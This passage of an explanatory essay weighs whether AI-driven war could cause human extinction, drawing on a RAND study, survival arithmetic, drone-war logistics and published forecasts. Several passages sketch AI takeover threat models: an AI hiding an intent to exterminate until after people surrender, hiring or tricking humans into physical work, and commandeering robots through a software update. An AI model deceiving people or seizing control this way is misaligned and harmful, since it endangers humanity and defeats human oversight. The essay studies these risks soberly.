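A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025). The organisation argues that an AI system could defeat humanity by taking control, without first killing everyone, and could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

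The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people before a country of 9 million surrendered. It shows that a conqueror can gain control by killing a very small share of a population. But German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and most Dutch people could expect to live through an occupation. People who knew that surrender meant extermination would have more reason to go on fighting. To gain control this way before exterminating a population, an AI system would have to hide that intention or form it only after the surrender.

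Vermeer's team asked how an AI system could kill people who were trying to survive, while the Observatory asks how it could gain power over them. An AI system that ruled the world for centuries could acquire all four capabilities on the RAND list, so the study provides little reassurance about that case. This case also differs from a war that continues until everyone is dead, because the war would end in an AI victory and the deaths would come during the peace that followed, as in one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios.

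The Observatory's other main objection does count against the RAND study. The study's hypothesis covers every possible scenario, but the team examined only three kinds and gave no reason why a very advanced AI system would limit itself to those. Failing to find a workable plan in three areas is weak evidence that none exists.

It is hard to know how much weight to give methods nobody has thought of, and people disagree partly because they can't rule out a threat that nobody can specify. One reader of the reply asked for an example of a strategy the team had missed. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety in September 2026, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, dismissing the arguments as science fiction.

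The Observatory also doubts that an AI system would need capable robots, because it could hire people or trick them into doing the physical work. This might be true at the start of an attack, but hiring or tricking people would be harder once the workers and their families were dying too.

Vermeer and his colleagues thought a capable enemy might well combine several methods. No single method would then have to kill everyone, so their finding that nuclear weapons alone would not do so doesn't settle whether a war fought with several kinds of weapons could cause extinction.

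### Could small groups survive?

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's population would leave about 800,000. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, an essay from the effective altruism community, considers a disaster of that size that also wrecks infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. It argues that extinction would still be fairly unlikely, because hundreds of thousands of survivors could live on leftover food at first. It also predicts that survivors of a less severe disaster would later return to traditional farming.

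Food stocks meant for 8 billion people would be enormous for 800,000, but the survivors would have to reach the food before it spoiled, and then learn to farm in a colder climate with whatever seed they had.

Humanity's survival would also depend on how the survivors were spread out. One bad winter could kill 800,000 people living in the same region, but if they lived in many separate places, only one group would have to survive. The table shows the chance that every group would die out if each group's fate were independent of the others'.

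| Chance that each group lasts | All of 10 groups die out | All of 100 groups die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | Less than one in a billion |

The groups' fates would not be fully independent, because the same cold and shortages would affect all of them. A weapon that could hunt down one group might also be able to hunt down the next. Even so, an attacker or disaster would have to wipe out every group to cause extinction, and the table shows why that is so much harder than causing mass death.

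Very small communities can last for a long time. The one on Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, has lasted for two centuries. It has fewer than 300 people, who descend mostly from about 15 settlers and have unusually high rates of asthma because of their small gene pool. But ships have always brought the island some supplies, and survivors of a global war might have no such help.

Survival would not guarantee recovery. Someone replying to *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* pointed out that permanently losing industrial technology might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died, since the survivors could no longer deflect an asteroid, for example. The same person thought this scenario fairly unlikely. Vermeer's team worried more generally that a small population would be vulnerable to the next disaster and might die out even if it were large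 enough to recover.

Unless survivors faced a continuing threat from the war itself, they would probably have many centuries to rebuild before a natural disaster wiped them out. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, nearly all of it without farming or industry. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long. The true yearly risk was probably lower, which suggests a risk of less than 0.1 per cent per century for people living much as our ancestors did. This estimate may be too optimistic for people in a damaged environment, and the record may mislead us because only a species that had survived could look back on it.

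### What a war machine would need

Autonomous weapons could be such a threat if they kept hunting people after governments had collapsed. They would need ammunition and replacement machines, since attack drones usually destroy themselves when they hit. Ukraine's figures for September 2026 include about 256,000 drone strikes, or roughly eight for each Russian soldier killed or wounded. At that rate, killing 10 million people would take nearly 80 million strikes, or about 25 years at September's pace.

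This is only a rough guide to scale. Many of the Ukrainian strikes hit equipment, and unarmed civilians would be easier to kill than soldiers trained to avoid drones. On the other hand, the casualties included the wounded as well as the dead, and the strikes depended on pilots, factories and lorries. Most of the targets were also close to a known front line, whereas survivors could be scattered across several continents, many of them thousands of kilometres from the nearest launch site.

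The machines would need energy too. Small drones usually fly for less than an hour on one battery charge. Solar panels could recharge them, but their batteries, motors and propellers wear out within years. Landmines last for decades without power, but they kill only people who come near them.

Repair would be harder than either. A drone factory depends on mines, power stations and chip plants, and the machines in those chip plants contain parts from many countries. All of this would have to survive the war that killed everyone else. Vermeer's team expected the infrastructure that AI now relies on to shut down once enough people had died.

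That obstacle could shrink. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. Such an update would quickly give the system a large workforce. The update alone would not enable the robots to run a mine or repair a power station, but robots that could do such work in peacetime could also do it after a war. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario assumes an economy in which robots can do this work.

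The last requirement is that the weapons keep pursuing a goal after the government that set it is gone. Most military orders are limited. A drone ordered to destroy tanks in one valley would not cross an ocean to kill civilians. Orders to defend a border or respond to every attack are more dangerous because they have no natural end, and two automated armies could keep fighting for as long as their supplies lasted. People caught between them might die in large numbers, but these orders would not direct the machines to hunt down survivors elsewhere.

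For such a war to kill everyone, the machines would have to target almost everyone. If each side's weapons attacked only the enemy's citizens, the two sides might kill both populations, but they would have no reason to attack Argentina or New Zealand. The weapons might attack people everywhere if they lost the ability to tell friend from enemy, or if their makers defined an enemy so loosely that any human counted. Either would be a serious design fault, and it would have to remain uncorrected through testing and the early months of the war.

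Governments could lower the danger by making weapons stop unless someone regularly renewed their orders. An army would then stop fighting some time after its leaders died. But an enemy could also stop the army by killing the people who renewed the orders, so a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might reject this safeguard. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of the same fear, so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders.

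### What forecasters have estimated

In one of the best-known estimates, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at roughly 1 in 1,000 (*The Precipice*, 2020). His term "existential catastrophe" includes a permanent collapse of civilization that some people survive, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

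Ord thought the indirect effects of war were much more dangerous. He estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the century at about 1 in 6. He guessed that about a tenth of that risk would disappear if people could be certain that the great powers would not fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war. Great-power war could add to other dangers by pushing states to build more destructive weapons and by making it harder for them to cooperate on safety. Ord's figures are one person's careful guesses, but his estimate for great-power war comes closer than most to measuring the danger that worries AI researchers.

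In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records on questions about the near future. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause this by 2100 was below 0.1 per cent, and the specialists' was several times higher but still below 1 per cent. Both groups thought nuclear weapons were far more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity than to cause extinction, so they expected people to survive most wars of that size.

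In the institute's 2024 nuclear study, more than 100 nuclear experts and about 40 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, a much smaller disaster than extinction. The median estimate was about 5 per cent among the experts and about 1 per cent among the forecasters.

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of threats to health. It placed both the malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict with nuclear famine in a category of threats "with the potential to lead to human extinction by 2100", according to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. This is a judgement about what could happen, not a forecast that extinction is likely. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a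 statement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

The commission also estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life worldwide by 2100, about as many as obesity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports "wide divergence" among the forecasters who worked on the AI risk. The estimate is also theoretical, because no malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster. This total can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because a small chance of losing everyone and a high chance of a lesser disaster could produce the same number.

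| Forecast | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | Within 100 years | About 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear weapons | 2100 | Below 0.1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear weapons | 2100 | Below 1% |
| Forecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 2045 | About 1% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 2045 | About 5% |

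Estimates of extinction risk from AI are often much higher, but they concern AI in general rather than AI-driven war. Vermeer says forecasters commonly put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That is a personal estimate, and it would be wrong to quote it as the probability that an AI-driven war ends in extinction.

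### Why the numbers differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in the severity and deadline that the questions specify. A war that killed ten million people would still leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the nuclear experts' estimate of 5 per cent by 2045 would rise to about 17 per cent by 2100.

The forecasters also differ in background. Nuclear specialists know more about weapons and crises, but people who already fear nuclear war may be more likely to choose the field. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events months ahead, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions or can score these forecasts in time to learn from them. If the world reaches 2100 without a nuclear war, estimates of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent will both still look reasonable.

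The science cannot settle the difference either, because the gaps in data and modelling that the National Academies identified prevent anyone from calculating the precise social effects of a given nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* also describes the subject as deeply uncertain.

None of these forecasts shows how much AI adds to the risk of war. Risk assessments usually divide the subject by hazard. RAND (2024), for example, assessed AI, nuclear war, asteroids, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the US government. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two main fears about AI: that people will turn it into a weapon, or that they will lose control of it. A war that began because AI made a submarine fleet look vulnerable wouldn't fit neatly into either category.

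Forecasters asked about nuclear war could have included AI in their estimates, because the questions covered every cause. But most of the figures in the table are from 2022 or earlier, or cover only the years up to 2045, and readers can't tell from a single number what its author assumed about AI. To measure AI's effect, forecasters would have to give one estimate for a world in which armies adopt AI quickly and another for a world in which they don't. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk*, a summary of a book chapter, mentions six ways in which AI in or around nuclear systems could make escalation more likely. Each would need its own estimate, and several might happen together.

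The table below uses a simple calculation to show which part of the forecast matters most. The figures in the first row are invented, chosen to produce the same total as Ord's estimate. Each of the other rows changes one or more of them.

| AI's effect | Great-power war this century | War becomes nuclear | Nuclear war leads to extinction | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
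| Doubles the chance of war | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Doubles the chance of war and of escalation | 40% | 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Makes both certain | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Only makes survival harder | 20% | 25% | 20% | 1% |

With these figures, the chance of extinction would be only 2 per cent even if nuclear war were certain. AI could raise the overall risk to 1 per cent without making war more likely, if it made the survivors ten times as likely to die out. Most research on military AI is about the first two steps, how wars start and how they escalate. Forecasters have much less evidence about the last step, because it depends on whether future machines could supply and repair themselves, and on whether anyone would order them to hunt survivors.
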